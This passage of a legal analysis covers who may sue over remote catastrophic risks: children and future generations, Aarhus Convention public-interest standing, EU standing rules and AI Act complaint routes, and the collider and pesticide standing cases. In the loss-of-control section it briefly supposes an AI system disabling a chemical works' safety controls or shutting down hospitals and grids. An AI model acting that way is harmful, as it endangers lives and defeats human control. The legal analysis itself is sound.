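The European Court has not treated youth as sufficient for victim status. In *Duarte Agostinho*, six young applicants argued that climate change would affect their generation worst, and they invoked the ban on discrimination as well as the rights to life and private life. University College Cork's *Agostinho v. Portugal* records that Save the Children, an intervener, asked the Court not to apply "an excessively exacting standard" to admissibility or proof where children were concerned. The Court dismissed the case on other grounds. It has since rejected young applicants in *Greenpeace Nordic* and *Fliegenschnee* because they had not shown that they were personally affected severely enough.

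The argument from age nevertheless has a sound mathematical basis. Suppose a disaster has the same probability *p* of killing a person each year. Over *n* years, her total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, someone who would otherwise live another ten years has a risk of about 1%, while a child who would otherwise live another seventy has a risk of about 6.8%. If the danger grows over time, as with global warming, the difference is larger.

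Most of the additional risk a child faces because of her age lies decades ahead, so a court that requires imminence will give it little weight. All children of her age also share that risk, so admitting her claim on that basis would mean admitting claims from a large part of the population. Age is therefore most useful to an applicant who has other evidence. For example, a child with severe asthma can show that heat or smoke harms her now, and then rely on her age to show how long the harm will last.

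### Suing for generations yet unborn

The best-known case in which people sued on behalf of unborn generations comes from the Philippines. In 1990 a group of children, their parents and an environmental organisation asked a court to cancel every logging licence in the country and to stop the government issuing new ones. They claimed that rainforest had covered some 16 million hectares of the country 25 years earlier, that only about 850,000 hectares of old-growth forest remained, and that loggers were clearing 200,000 hectares a year. The children said they represented "their generation as well as generations yet unborn".

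The trial judge in *Oposa vs. Factoran* dismissed the case because it raised a political question and stated no specific legal right. The Supreme Court reversed him, and Davide (1993) wrote in its judgment that the judges had "no difficulty" in letting the children sue for themselves, for others of their generation and for succeeding generations. He based this on the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology and on each generation's responsibility to preserve nature for the next. He added that by asserting their own right, the children were also performing their duty to later generations.

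Lawyers disagree about whether this passage is binding or *obiter dictum*, a remark that was not necessary to the decision. There are good reasons to consider it *obiter*. The government had not contested the children's right to bring a class action, and the children could sue for themselves anyway, so the result would have been the same without any mention of the unborn. But Davide presented the passage as a ruling on standing and dealt with it separately, before the merits. Justice Florentino Feliciano, who agreed only with the result, observed that the class seemed to include everyone living in the country, now or in the future. He thought the Court had left open whether such a broad group could sue in all circumstances.

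The dispute matters less in the Philippines now, because the Supreme Court's 2010 rules for environmental cases expressly let citizens sue on behalf of generations yet unborn. It still matters to foreign lawyers who cite *Oposa* as a precedent. In 2015, in a case brought in the name of whales and dolphins, Justice Marvic Leonen proposed abandoning the doctrine or confining it to narrow circumstances, including a catastrophe so imminent that it required immediate protective measures and the absence of conflicting interests among the people represented. But when a catastrophe is that close, living people are also in danger and can usually sue for themselves.

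The judgment also had limited practical effect, since it cancelled no licences and only sent the case back so that the children could add the licence holders as defendants. For claimants elsewhere, it is mainly useful as evidence that a court can hear such a case if national law gives it a suitable right to enforce. The UN Human Rights Committee had avoided the issue of future generations' standing in *E.H.P. v. Canada*.

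### The argument for the unborn

The argument that the unborn have claims of their own has three premises:

1. **Rights.** People born in the future will have human rights.
2. **Violation.** What a state does now can violate those rights.
3. **Enforcement.** Someone may go to court now to enforce them.

Liebenberg, Khalfan and colleagues (2023), in *Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations*, point out that no human rights treaty limits rights to people living now. They define a victim as a member of a future generation who faces "a substantial and reasonably foreseeable risk" of a violation, and they want representatives of such victims to have standing. They would also place the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on a dangerous activity. Their examples of violations include developing weapons of mass destruction and developing or using AI systems that threaten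 the rights of future generations. OpenGlobalRights' *The Maastricht Principles* also lists rapid AI development among the dangers that have drawn attention to the subject.

The *Principles* do not bind states, and Maastricht University classes them as an expert opinion. The 58 people who originally endorsed them included three members of the committee that decided *Sacchi* and two serving members of the UN Human Rights Committee, but all signed in a personal capacity. The drafters say the text partly clarifies existing law and partly develops it, so a lawyer who cites a principle still has to show that a treaty, judgment or established practice supports it.

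The first premise is hard to deny if it means only that a girl born in 2090 will have a right to life in 2090. Liebenberg and colleagues go further and hold that future generations are already legally entitled to human rights. The European Convention does not support this, because it requires states to protect people "within their jurisdiction", and the Court said in *KlimaSeniorinnen* that these obligations extend to individuals currently alive. In *Justice in the Liminal*, Heri (2024) counts the absence of rights for future generations among the Convention system's main gaps. In 2021 the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a protocol that would recognise the right of "present and future generations" to a decent environment. It would bind only the states that ratified it, and governments had not adopted it when Heri wrote.

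However, the argument works even if future people have no rights now, as long as a duty exists now and breaking it will later violate someone's rights. A builder who installs faulty wiring in a nursery endangers children who are not yet born, and it would be odd to say that he did nothing wrong because they had no rights on the day he did the work.

### Who will exist depends on what we do

The main philosophical objection, known as the non-identity problem, concerns the second premise. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave its best-known statement in 1984. Suppose a government buries radioactive waste cheaply instead of safely. The decision changes where people work and live, and therefore whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the population consists of different individuals from those who would have lived under the safe policy. In 2150 the waste leaks and kills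 a forty-year-old woman. She would never have existed under the safe policy, so it is hard to say that the cheap one made her worse off.

One reply is that a violation of rights does not depend on such a comparison. The leak kills the woman, and a state that exposes people to deadly waste fails to protect their lives whether or not they owe their existence to the same decision. When applicants are living people, courts already ask whether the state met its obligations, and they would not excuse a failure because the applicant's life had been good on the whole. The reply is persuasive when people die or fall seriously ill, but less so when a policy merely leaves later generations poorer, because their lives may still meet any minimum standard that human rights law guarantees.

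Another reply is that the state owes its duty to whoever will live near the waste, just as a school must provide a safe building for next year's pupils even though nobody knows who they will be. This avoids the problem of identity, but it fits badly with procedures that require an individual victim. It also makes the claim closer to trusteeship, in which the present generation looks after the planet for its successors and no particular person holds the right.

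The objection is also serious only for people conceived after a policy has had time to change how others live. It does not affect children who are already alive, because today's decisions cannot change whether they were born, and it has little force for babies born in the next few months.

### A victim who does not exist yet

The third premise faces a legal objection. A person who does not exist cannot claim to be a victim or authorise anyone to make that claim for her.

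Supporters can answer that the European Court already accepts some representatives, as it did in *Câmpeanu* and *KlimaSeniorinnen*. But Câmpeanu was alive when the state failed him, and the Swiss association's case concerned the rights of living people, so neither precedent goes as far as *Oposa*, which allowed children to sue on behalf of generations not yet born.

It is also unclear who should speak for the unborn. One group might oppose nuclear power on their behalf because of the waste, while another might demand it because of global warming. The unborn cannot dismiss a lawyer who misrepresents them, as living clients can. Liebenberg and colleagues suggest official representatives such as ombudspersons, guardians or designated seats in parliament. A guardian appointed by law would at least have a clear mandate, although a government that wanted to avoid lawsuits might appoint a timid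 one. Parliaments would have to create such an office, since an international court cannot appoint a guardian on its own initiative.

### The two advisory opinions of 2025

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports that the opinion does not bind states and that the General Assembly's questions referred to people "of the present and future generations" harmed by climate change.

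The judges described present generations as trustees of humanity who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on. They called this idea intergenerational equity and held that governments must consider the interests of future generations when carrying out their existing obligations. But they treated it only as a guide to interpreting other rules. It must operate "without displacing or exceeding the limits of the applicable law", and it is not a separate obligation under the climate treaties.

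Commentators disagree about how much the ICJ's climate advisory opinion achieved for future generations. International Law Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations* (2026) agrees with the Court's Vice-President, Julia Sebutinde, who criticised her colleagues for not answering the part of the question about future generations. Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations' *What the ICJ's historic climate advisory opinion means for intergenerational justice* (2025) argues that the Court turned an ethical intuition into legal duties of prevention, due diligence and cooperation. Those duties benefit future people, but they come from treaties and customary law rather than intergenerational equity. A judge could use that principle to give more weight to distant effects when a living person complains, but it would not justify admitting a complaint on behalf of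 someone unborn.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights published an advisory opinion on the climate emergency the same month. International Law Blog reports that it dealt with obligations to future generations in detail. The court recognised a right to a healthy climate, which it considered to protect present and future generations collectively. This gives the unborn a firmer place in human rights law than the judges in The Hague did, but the opinion is also advisory and concerns the Americas, so applicants in Strasbourg cannot rely on it to meet the victim requirement.

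### If no later generation exists

Extinction creates a further difficulty because the people it would prevent from being born would not be its victims. Suppose that a catastrophe might kill everyone in 2060. People born between now and then would die in it and would be victims in the ordinary sense. Those who would have been born after 2060 either never exist, so nobody can violate their rights, or are born because the catastrophe did not happen, so it has not harmed them.

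The *Maastricht Principles* have the same problem. Liebenberg and colleagues define future generations as those "that do not yet exist but will exist", so if an event stopped all later births, the definition would cover nobody after that date. Treating the prevention of people's existence as itself a violation would imply a right to be conceived. No human rights treaty contains such a right, and any policy that lowered the birth rate would infringe it.

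Trusteeship offers a better basis for objecting to extinction. A generation that destroys humanity fails in its duty to pass on what it received, even if no successor is left to complain. Consistent with this view, the *Principles* call for particular caution where conduct threatens the Earth's ability to sustain human life. But such a duty does not establish who may enforce it, and it cannot supply the individual victim that human rights procedures require.

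Only living people, or those acting for them, can therefore bring a claim about extinction. A six-year-old would be a stronger applicant than any representative of people who might be born in the next century, because she already exists, the catastrophe would kill her, and the identity objection does not apply to her. She would still have to show that the danger was close enough and affected her personally, and her age would help only a little with either.

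## Public-interest standing under the Aarhus Convention

In most of Europe, an environmental organisation can ask a national court to cancel a nuclear power station's permit without showing that the station endangers any particular person. This right comes from the Aarhus Convention, a treaty signed in Aarhus, Denmark, in June 1998. The European Court of Human Rights cited the treaty as one reason for letting associations bring climate cases. The United Kingdom is a party to the treaty, but the United States and Canada have not joined, although they belong to the UN commission that sponsored it.

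### Information, participation and access to justice

The Centre for International Law's *1998 Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (1998) reproduces the text, which has three parts:

1. **Access to information.** Anyone may ask a public authority for environmental information without stating an interest, and the authority normally has a month to provide it. It may refuse if disclosure would harm national defence, public security or commercial confidentiality, among other interests, but it must interpret these exceptions restrictively.
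2. **Public participation.** Before authorities permit certain activities, they must consult the public concerned while all options are still open, and take due account of the result. Weaker duties apply to plans, policies and regulations.
3. **Access to justice.** Article 9 requires states to let people go to court over refused information, permits and breaches of environmental law. The procedures must be fair, timely and "not prohibitively expensive".

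The rules on standing depend on Article 2(5), which defines the "public concerned" as people affected or likely to be affected by an environmental decision, or who have an interest in it. Organisations that promote environmental protection and meet any requirements of national law "shall be deemed to have an interest". A court must therefore treat them as interested even if the decision does not affect their members or property.

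Article 9(2) of the Aarhus Convention provides for public-interest standing to challenge permits. Some countries let anyone with a sufficient interest bring a challenge, while others require claimants to allege that the permit impairs their rights. A qualifying organisation automatically meets either condition and can challenge both the procedure and the substance of the decision.

Article 9(3) covers a wider range of subjects than Article 9(2) but gives organisations a weaker guarantee of standing. It requires states to let members of the public challenge acts and omissions by authorities or private persons that contravene national environmental law. If a factory dumps more waste than its permit allows and the inspectors do nothing, an organisation could challenge either the factory or the inspectors. But claimants must meet "the criteria, if any," in national law, and Article 9(3) does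 not itself treat organisations as meeting them.

| | Aarhus, Article 9(2) | Aarhus, Article 9(3) | European Convention, Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | National court or similar body | National court or authority | Strasbourg |
| Subject | Permits for certain activities | Breaches of national environmental law | Violations of human rights by a state |
| What an organisation must show | An environmental purpose, and any national requirements | Any national criteria | That it is a victim itself, or that it meets the 2024 criteria in a climate case |

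The European Court of Human Rights rejected Greenpeace-Luxembourg's complaint about a steelworks because an association cannot itself suffer from air pollution. Under Article 9(2) of the Aarhus Convention, the association would not need to show that it had suffered. A national court would still consider how dangerous the steelworks was, but only to decide whether the permit was lawful, not whether to hear the case.

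The Aarhus Convention also forbids discrimination based on citizenship, residence or where an organisation has its seat. A family living across the border from a planned nuclear plant can therefore use the courts of the state that permits the plant on the same terms as local residents, although the family probably could not bring a complaint against that state at the European Court of Human Rights.

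The European Convention is more useful than the Aarhus Convention when the necessary law does not exist, as may be the case for a new technology that parliaments have barely begun to regulate. The Swiss association won largely because Switzerland's climate legislation had gaps. An Aarhus claimant has to identify a law that someone has broken, and the treaty's definition of a public authority excludes bodies acting in a legislative capacity.

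### How Austria recognises organisations

Austria shows what "requirements under national law" can mean in practice. BMLUK's *Erläuterungen zum Antrag auf Anerkennung einer Umweltorganisation*, guidance from the environment ministry, sets out the conditions for recognition:

- **Purpose.** The organisation is an association or foundation whose statutes make environmental protection its primary aim.
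- **Non-profit status.** It pursues charitable aims as tax law defines them.
- **Age.** It has existed with that purpose for at least three years.
- **Size.** An association has at least one hundred members. If it does not want to hand over their names, a notary or auditor can confirm the number.

Recognition covers the provinces where the organisation works and those bordering them. It allows the organisation to take part in environmental impact proceedings and to appeal to the administrative courts. But the organisation must file written objections while the project documents are on public display, and it cannot raise new subjects later. The basic application costs less than €30, plus a fee for each attachment.

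An organisation that meets every condition still has no rights in these proceedings until the ministry issues its decision. Austria's administrative courts have applied the same approach to Article 9(3), according to a summary on the legal website Jusline. The ministry reviews each organisation every three years. In another ruling on Jusline, the court rejected an appeal by an association that lost its recognition in 2020 for submitting incomplete documents.

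These conditions are easy to check and keep out companies and individual campaigners, but they favour established groups. A group of sixty people formed in 2026 to oppose a planned nuclear waste store would need forty more members and could not apply until 2029. It would have to persuade a recognised organisation, such as Greenpeace, to act instead. The Swiss association petitioned its government in the year it was founded, so it would have been too new to qualify under the Austrian rule.

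### The Plaumann rule

The European Union is a party to the Aarhus Convention, but its own courts are much less accessible. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a person can ask them to annul an EU act only if it is addressed to her, is of "direct and individual concern" to her, or is a non-legislative act of general application that concerns her directly and needs no implementing measures.

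The Court of Justice defined individual concern in 1963, in a case brought by Plaumann, a German importer of clementines. The challenged act must affect the applicant because of attributes peculiar to her, or circumstances that set her apart from everyone else, so that she is in the same position as someone to whom it is addressed. Plaumann's challenge failed because anyone could start importing clementines.

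In *Carvalho*, the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this rule to climate change (*Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber)*, 2021). Thirty-six people from Europe, Kenya and Fiji, and an association of young Sámi, challenged the EU's 2018 climate legislation. They wanted the EU to cut emissions by at least 50% to 60% from 1990 levels by 2030, instead of 40%. They argued that warming affected each of them differently, some through drought and others through floods or melting snow.

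The Court answered that climate change is likely to affect everyone in some way, and that differences in its effects do not single anyone out. It also held that applicants do not gain standing merely because legislation might infringe fundamental rights, since legislation nearly always affects somebody's rights and everyone would then have standing. The association lacked standing because its members had none.

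The applicants called it paradoxical that nobody could sue precisely when the EU's failure had far-reaching consequences. They proposed admitting anyone whose fundamental rights a law seriously infringed, if no other effective remedy existed. The Court replied that it could not set aside a condition written into the treaty. This answer is weak because the treaty requires only "individual concern", and the Court itself supplied the strict definition.

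The Plaumann rule is even harder to satisfy than the European Court of Human Rights' high-intensity exposure test. A man whose disease paralyses him in the heat has a serious argument under that test because he suffers so badly, but he would probably fail at the Court of Justice because other people have the same disease.

In *Sabo*, people and associations from five EU countries and the United States challenged a directive that counts energy from burning forest wood as renewable. They relied on the Aarhus Convention, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Order of the Court (Eighth Chamber)* (2021) that Article 9(3) does not apply to legislation. The judges added that only the member states could reform the system.

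*The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* contrasts this approach with Strasbourg's and considers how *KlimaSeniorinnen* affects it. The Strasbourg judgment puts pressure on the Court of Justice to reconsider its approach but does not oblige it to, because the EU is not a party to the European Convention.

### The compliance committee and the reform of 2021

The Aarhus Convention's compliance committee accepts complaints from the public, and ClientEarth complained to it about the EU in 2008. ClientEarth's *Aarhus Compliance Committee finds the EU in violation* reports that the committee concluded in draft findings of June 2016 that the EU was not complying with the Convention. ClientEarth took this as confirmation that the Court's reading of the treaty was too strict for the Convention. The committee also asked the EU to amend its legislation on the subject, according to ClientEarth's *Compliance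 Committee of the Aarhus Convention rules EU in breach of access*.

The committee's findings do not bind the EU. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, the European Commission rejected them, but the EU adopted a compromise position after pressure from national ministers. *Industry views on Aarhus Compliance Committee findings on access to justice*, a paper by the chemical industry lobby Cefic, argues that Article 9(3) lets each party choose its admissibility conditions and allows the EU to leave review to national courts. The text does allow such choices, but the committee has long held that the criteria must not be so strict that they exclude almost all environmental organisations, as the Plaumann rule did.

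The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1367/2006* (2006), known as the Aarhus Regulation, lets a qualifying organisation ask an EU institution to review one of the institution's own acts. The institution addresses its reply to the organisation, which can then challenge the reply in court without satisfying the Plaumann rule. ClientEarth used this procedure against the European Investment Bank, which had refused to review its approval of finance for a biomass power station in Spain. The EU's General Court annulled the refusal in January 2021, Agence Europe (2021) reported.

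Originally the procedure covered only measures of individual scope adopted under environmental law, such as an authorisation for one company. An amendment of October 2021 extended it to any non-legislative act with legal and external effects that may contravene environmental law. Since April 2023, people other than environmental organisations can also request a review, through a lawyer or a qualifying organisation, if they meet one of two conditions:

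- **Impaired rights.** The breach directly affects them in comparison with the public at large.
- **Public interest.** At least 4,000 people from five or more member states support the request, including at least 250 from each of those five.

A person who fears a danger that everyone shares would struggle to prove that it affects her more than the general public, but she could collect signatures instead. *Carvalho* and *Sabo* would still fail today because both cases concerned legislation.

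### Software in diesel cars

The Court of Justice has been more generous about access to national courts. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (C-873/19), decided in November 2022, the association of that name challenged the German motor transport authority's approval of software in Volkswagen diesel cars that reduced exhaust cleaning when the outside temperature fell below 15°C. German law let associations contest permits for projects such as factories, but not approvals of products.

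The Court held that Germany could not exclude product approvals in this way. It relied on Article 9(3) together with the right to an effective remedy in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A state may set criteria for who can sue, but it may not use them to prevent a recognised association from contesting breaches of a whole category of EU environmental law. The emissions rules counted as environmental law because their purpose was to reduce pollution, even though the EU had adopted them as internal market legislation.

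This is probably the most useful Aarhus judgment for cases about technology, because the organisation could challenge an official decision about how software behaved without identifying anyone the exhaust had made ill.

### Modified organisms, reactors and data centres

The Aarhus Convention originally required public participation in decisions on releasing genetically modified organisms only "to the extent feasible and appropriate". Governments agreed an amendment with a stronger rule in Almaty in May 2005, but it did not enter into force until 20 April 2025. The United Nations Treaty Collection lists 33 parties to the amendment, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* shows that Croatia joined in June 2026.

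According to ECOLEX's *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, the amendment places these decisions in a new Article 6 bis. Article 9(2) automatically covers only decisions under Article 6, so an organisation that wanted to challenge a trial like the French maize plot would have to rely on Article 9(3) or national law. The amendment shows that states can adapt the model to a disputed technology, though doing so may take twenty years.

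The list of activities in Annex I has always included nuclear installations such as power stations, enrichment plants and waste stores. It exempts only very small research reactors. However, states may exclude projects that serve national defence, so the Convention would have been of little use for challenging nuclear tests or cruise missiles.

Annex I does not list data centres, but it does list some of their equipment, such as combustion plants with a heat input of 50 megawatts or more. A plant at that threshold would produce about 20 megawatts of electricity if its generators converted 40% of the heat. Annex I also covers long high-voltage lines, very large groundwater withdrawals, and any other project for which national law requires an environmental assessment with public participation.

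An organisation could therefore often challenge the permit for a large data centre over its emissions or water use. A successful challenge might delay the training of a dangerous AI system, but only as a side effect. The permit concerns the building, so a data centre that ran on clean power and recycled its water would qualify regardless of which AI systems its owner developed there.

### Whether loss of control is an environmental matter

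Article 2(3) defines environmental information to include human health and safety only if the danger reaches people through the air, water, soil, living organisms or other elements of the environment. If an AI system disabled the safety controls of a chemical works and poisoned the air, the danger would meet this definition. An engineered virus released with an AI system's help arguably would too, since the definition mentions genetically modified organisms. But if a system killed people by shutting down hospitals and power grids, the danger might fall outside the definition because the environment might be almost unaffected.

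Article 5 is somewhat broader. When there is an imminent threat to "human health or the environment", authorities must immediately give the people who may be affected any information that could help them protect themselves. But this duty doesn't apply until the threat is imminent, and it doesn't require authorities to regulate the threat.

To go to court under Article 9(3), an organisation would also need to show a breach of law "relating to the environment", and most claims about loss of control would have to rely on AI law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists environmental protection among its purposes, and *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* suggests that a law's formal classification is not decisive, so a breach of the Act's duty to report incidents that seriously harm the environment might qualify. The argument is weaker for rules meant to keep AI systems under human control because, unlike the car emissions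 rules in that case, they are not meant to reduce pollution.

### What AI law offers now

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. Complainants do not have to be victims, so on this point the Act is as open as the Aarhus Convention. But the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The Act does not give the complainant a right to a decision, or to sue if the authority does nothing.

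The European Commission, not the national authorities, supervises the general-purpose AI models that pose the most serious risks. Among private parties, only companies that build products on these models have an express right to complain to the Commission about them. A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to systemic risks.

Consumer law goes further by letting approved consumer organisations bring representative actions to enforce certain laws, including the AI Act. They can seek an injunction against a company whose infringement may harm consumers collectively, without proving that anyone has suffered a loss. However, these actions cannot establish that a state failed to protect life, because they are brought against companies.

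The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, offers less than the Aarhus Convention. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations that result from AI, but only to the extent that a state's other international obligations already require them. "Persons concerned" must be able to complain to an authority, but the convention does not deem organisations to be concerned. It also does not cover activities that protect national security.

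The AI convention also appears not to be in force yet. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU, which is not a member, ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention had 21 signatories after Albania signed in June, but the Dutch Treaty Database's entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still listed no date of entry into force for the EU.

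### An Aarhus-type clause for AI

A clause that gave organisations comparable rights over dangerous AI systems would need at least these elements:

1. **Something to challenge.** Article 9(2) depends on permits, but the AI Act does not require a developer to obtain one before training or releasing a general-purpose model. A clause would have to create such a decision, or let organisations challenge an authority's failure to enforce existing duties.
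2. **Deemed interest.** Organisations that work to protect people from AI risks would have standing without naming a victim. Austria's current list could not serve, because an AI safety group does not have environmental protection as its primary purpose.
3. **Information.** Organisations would need access to safety assessments and incident reports, with narrow exceptions.
4. **Timely remedies.** Courts would need the power to suspend a release, since a judgment several years later could not undo it.

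Cost is an obvious objection to public-interest standing. Judges would need technical experts, authorities would have to defend more decisions, and a company might lose months to an unfounded claim. Courts could limit these costs and delays by hearing cases cheaply but requiring strong evidence before suspending a decision or activity. Even so, keeping litigation affordable for organisations means that someone else, usually the taxpayer, pays for part of it.

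Interest groups might also capture the procedure. A developer could fund an organisation to obstruct its competitors, and the Austrian conditions would not necessarily prevent this, because the 100-member minimum applies to associations but not to foundations. The law could require organisations to publish their funding. The danger is limited, though, because the court would decide only whether someone had broken the law. If a developer had skipped a compulsory safety test, the public would benefit from the ruling no matter who had paid for the lawsuit.

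Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer, because the best evidence that the authorities should have acted may be dangerous to publish. A report that an AI system can help design a pathogen, for example, could help someone make it. The Aarhus Convention allows authorities to withhold information for public security, but requires them to release whatever they can separate from it. They might disclose that an AI system had failed a test while keeping the method secret. An organisation could then prove that the authorities knew of the danger, but not that their response was inadequate, unless a judge or a security-cleared lawyer could read the rest.

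## Small probabilities of very large harm in earlier technology cases

An environmental organisation that relies on the Aarhus Convention doesn't have to identify a victim. Most people who fear a new technology have no such right, so they must show that it threatens them personally. Several people who feared that a technology could destroy the Earth have tried to show this.

CERN, an intergovernmental research organisation, built the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva to test theories in physics. The machine accelerates subatomic particles around a 27 km underground ring and makes them collide. A few people feared it might create a microscopic black hole that would grow and swallow the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) describes their lawsuits, in which no court had by then ruled on the merits. Johnson thought courts might soon face similar cases about genetic engineering, nanotechnology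 or artificially intelligent machines.

### The suits against the collider

| Where | Against | What the claimant had to show | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2008 | CERN | That the court could hear a case against CERN | CERN has immunity under a treaty |
| European Court of Human Rights, 2008 | Austria | Grounds for urgent interim measures | The Court gave no reasons |
| Hawaii, 2008; appeal, 2010 | US agencies and CERN | A "major Federal action"; on appeal, standing | The US role was too small; on appeal, no credible threat, causation or useful remedy |
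| Germany, 2010 | Germany | A possible violation of her own right to life | No coherent account of the danger |

The application to the European Court, *Goritschnig v. Austria*, included a request for interim measures to stop the collider from starting. According to Johnson, the Court refused the request in a brief email on 29 August 2008. The refusal is very weak evidence of the Court's view on victim status, because the Court may have refused because it doubted the danger, the urgency or Austria's power to stop CERN.

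In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, who represented themselves, sued over CERN's Large Hadron Collider. They feared it would create a black hole or start one of two other runaway reactions, one of which would turn the Earth into a single lump of exotic matter called a "strangelet". They relied on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case because American involvement was too limited for that law to apply. The United States had paid $531 million, which it calculated was less than a tenth of the construction cost, and had no vote on CERN's council.

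Gillmor did not rule on standing, although the government had raised it. According to Ashley Tan, an editor at the technology law review *MTTLR*, the government argued that Sancho's injury was not personal to him because the collider would have to destroy the entire world to affect him. On appeal, the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009) also argued, on behalf of a group of physicists, that the claim contained "no particularized injury".

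In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the federal appeals court did decide the case on standing. A claimant in an American federal court must show three things:

1. **Injury in fact.** Wagner needed a "credible threat of harm", but at most he had alleged "potential adverse consequences".
2. **Causation.** CERN controlled the collider, so the judges could not attribute the destruction of the Earth to the US government's failure to write an environmental report.
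3. **Redress.** Nobody had properly served the lawsuit on CERN, and an order against the US government would not have stopped the experiments.

The judges did not adopt the argument that a danger to the whole world cannot be personal. Their ruling is short and sets no precedent, so the omission is only weak evidence of what they thought. But Wagner would have lost for the same reasons if he had feared an explosion that would kill only him.

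### What the German court required

The German claimant lived in Zürich, about 220 km from the collider. She thought that in the worst case the planet might have less than five years left. She wanted the German government to use its position in CERN to limit collisions to energies already used in older accelerators. The administrative courts refused her request for urgent relief, and she took the case to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

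That court requires a claimant to show that an official act may be directly and currently violating her own fundamental rights. It did not make her finish the ordinary proceedings first, because the collider would probably have reached the energy she feared before a final judgment, and if she was right, she would have lost her rights for good. The young Portuguese applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* also pleaded urgency, without success, but unlike them she had tried the national courts' procedure for urgent relief.

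The judges then set out a sliding scale under which the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project might cause an "apocalyptic" event, current scientific knowledge must practically rule that event out. This principle concerns the state's duty, but it also lowers the probability a claimant has to show.

It does not excuse her from giving a coherent account of the danger. The court found several faults in hers:

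- She demanded that the state disprove her warning, when she first had to substantiate it.
- She relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline.
- She described chains of events, specific to this experiment, that nobody could check independently.

A claimant must also address evidence against her theory. In this case, that evidence included the fact that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in the atmosphere without destroying anything.

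The court held that these minimum requirements applied even when the feared harm was the destruction of the Earth. Otherwise, anyone could block any research by inventing a terrible enough consequence, and officials could not tell serious warnings from unfounded predictions. The court distinguished its earlier nuclear power cases, in which everyone agreed that radioactivity was deadly and disagreed only about whether engineers could contain it. A claimant is therefore in a better starting position if the danger is already recognised than if they must first prove it exists.

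The German test is easier for applicants to meet than the approach in *Tauira* and *Bordes*, where scientific disagreement counted against them. In Germany, a possibility that scientists seriously discuss, or cannot completely exclude, can be enough if the harm would be catastrophic. The judges also did not count it against the claimant that the catastrophe would kill everyone else too.

### A few expected cancers among half a million members

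Unlike the collider claimants, who could not reliably quantify the danger they alleged, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, had good figures for a far less dramatic danger. It challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that allowed farmers to keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer.

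An American association can sue if at least one member could sue alone, the case fits the association's purpose, and individual members need not take part in the suit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2006), the parties disputed whether any member had an injury. NRDC's expert expected the challenged EPA rule to cause a total of more than 10 deaths, 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers and 700 cataracts.

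In March 2006 the judges dismissed the case because they considered each member's annual risk trivial. They withdrew that ruling in August, after the EPA's own expert told them that lifetime risk was the more appropriate measure. The EPA put a person's lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 129,000, and the pesticide industry put it at 1 in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would develop cancer. It accepted that NRDC had standing but ruled against it on the merits.

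The D.C. Circuit generally requires a "substantial probability" of injury. No individual member had one, since even on the EPA's figure each had a better than 99.999% chance of escaping. The group did. If the members' risks were independent, the chance that at least one of half a million would develop cancer was

1 − (1 − 1/129,000)^500,000 ≈ 98%,

or about 92% on the industry's figure. The judges did not do this calculation. They wrote that the individual risk was "sufficient to support standing" and then gave the number of expected cancers, so it is unclear which of the two mattered more. They also declined to say whether courts should use numbers in this way at all.

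They did not ask whether the members were in more danger than other Americans, and the evidence concerned the general population. The case is therefore useful to someone who faces the same danger as everyone else.

### Why statistics failed in the national forests

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court took a stricter approach in *Summers et al. v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). Environmental groups challenged a rule that exempted small timber sales from public notice and comment. One member, Ara Marderosian, regularly visited a site where the government planned a sale, and the government conceded that he had standing. But the parties settled that part of the dispute. Another member, Jim Bensman, said he had visited many national forests and planned to visit more, but he did not link any particular sale to his plans.

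The national forests cover more than 190 million acres, an area larger than Texas. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a majority of five, saw "a chance" but "hardly a likelihood" that Bensman would come across an affected site. The four dissenters, led by Justice Stephen Breyer, would have accepted a realistic likelihood that some member would suffer harm. They noted, in a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *New Standing Decision* (2009), that the Forest Service would sell timber on "many thousands" of small parcels. With so many sales and so many members, at least one member's visit would very probably be spoiled.

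Scalia replied that this approach "would make a mockery of our prior cases", according to ABA Journal's *Scalia Rejects Standing Based on Affidavit of Frequent Forest Visitor*. A review on the legal website Jotwell describes the rejection of "probabilistic standing" as potentially the ruling's main effect, and one that many commentators missed. Mank (2010), in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, prefers a "realistic threat" test. He expected the decision to have the most effect in the Ninth Circuit, which had been more liberal than the court in Washington.

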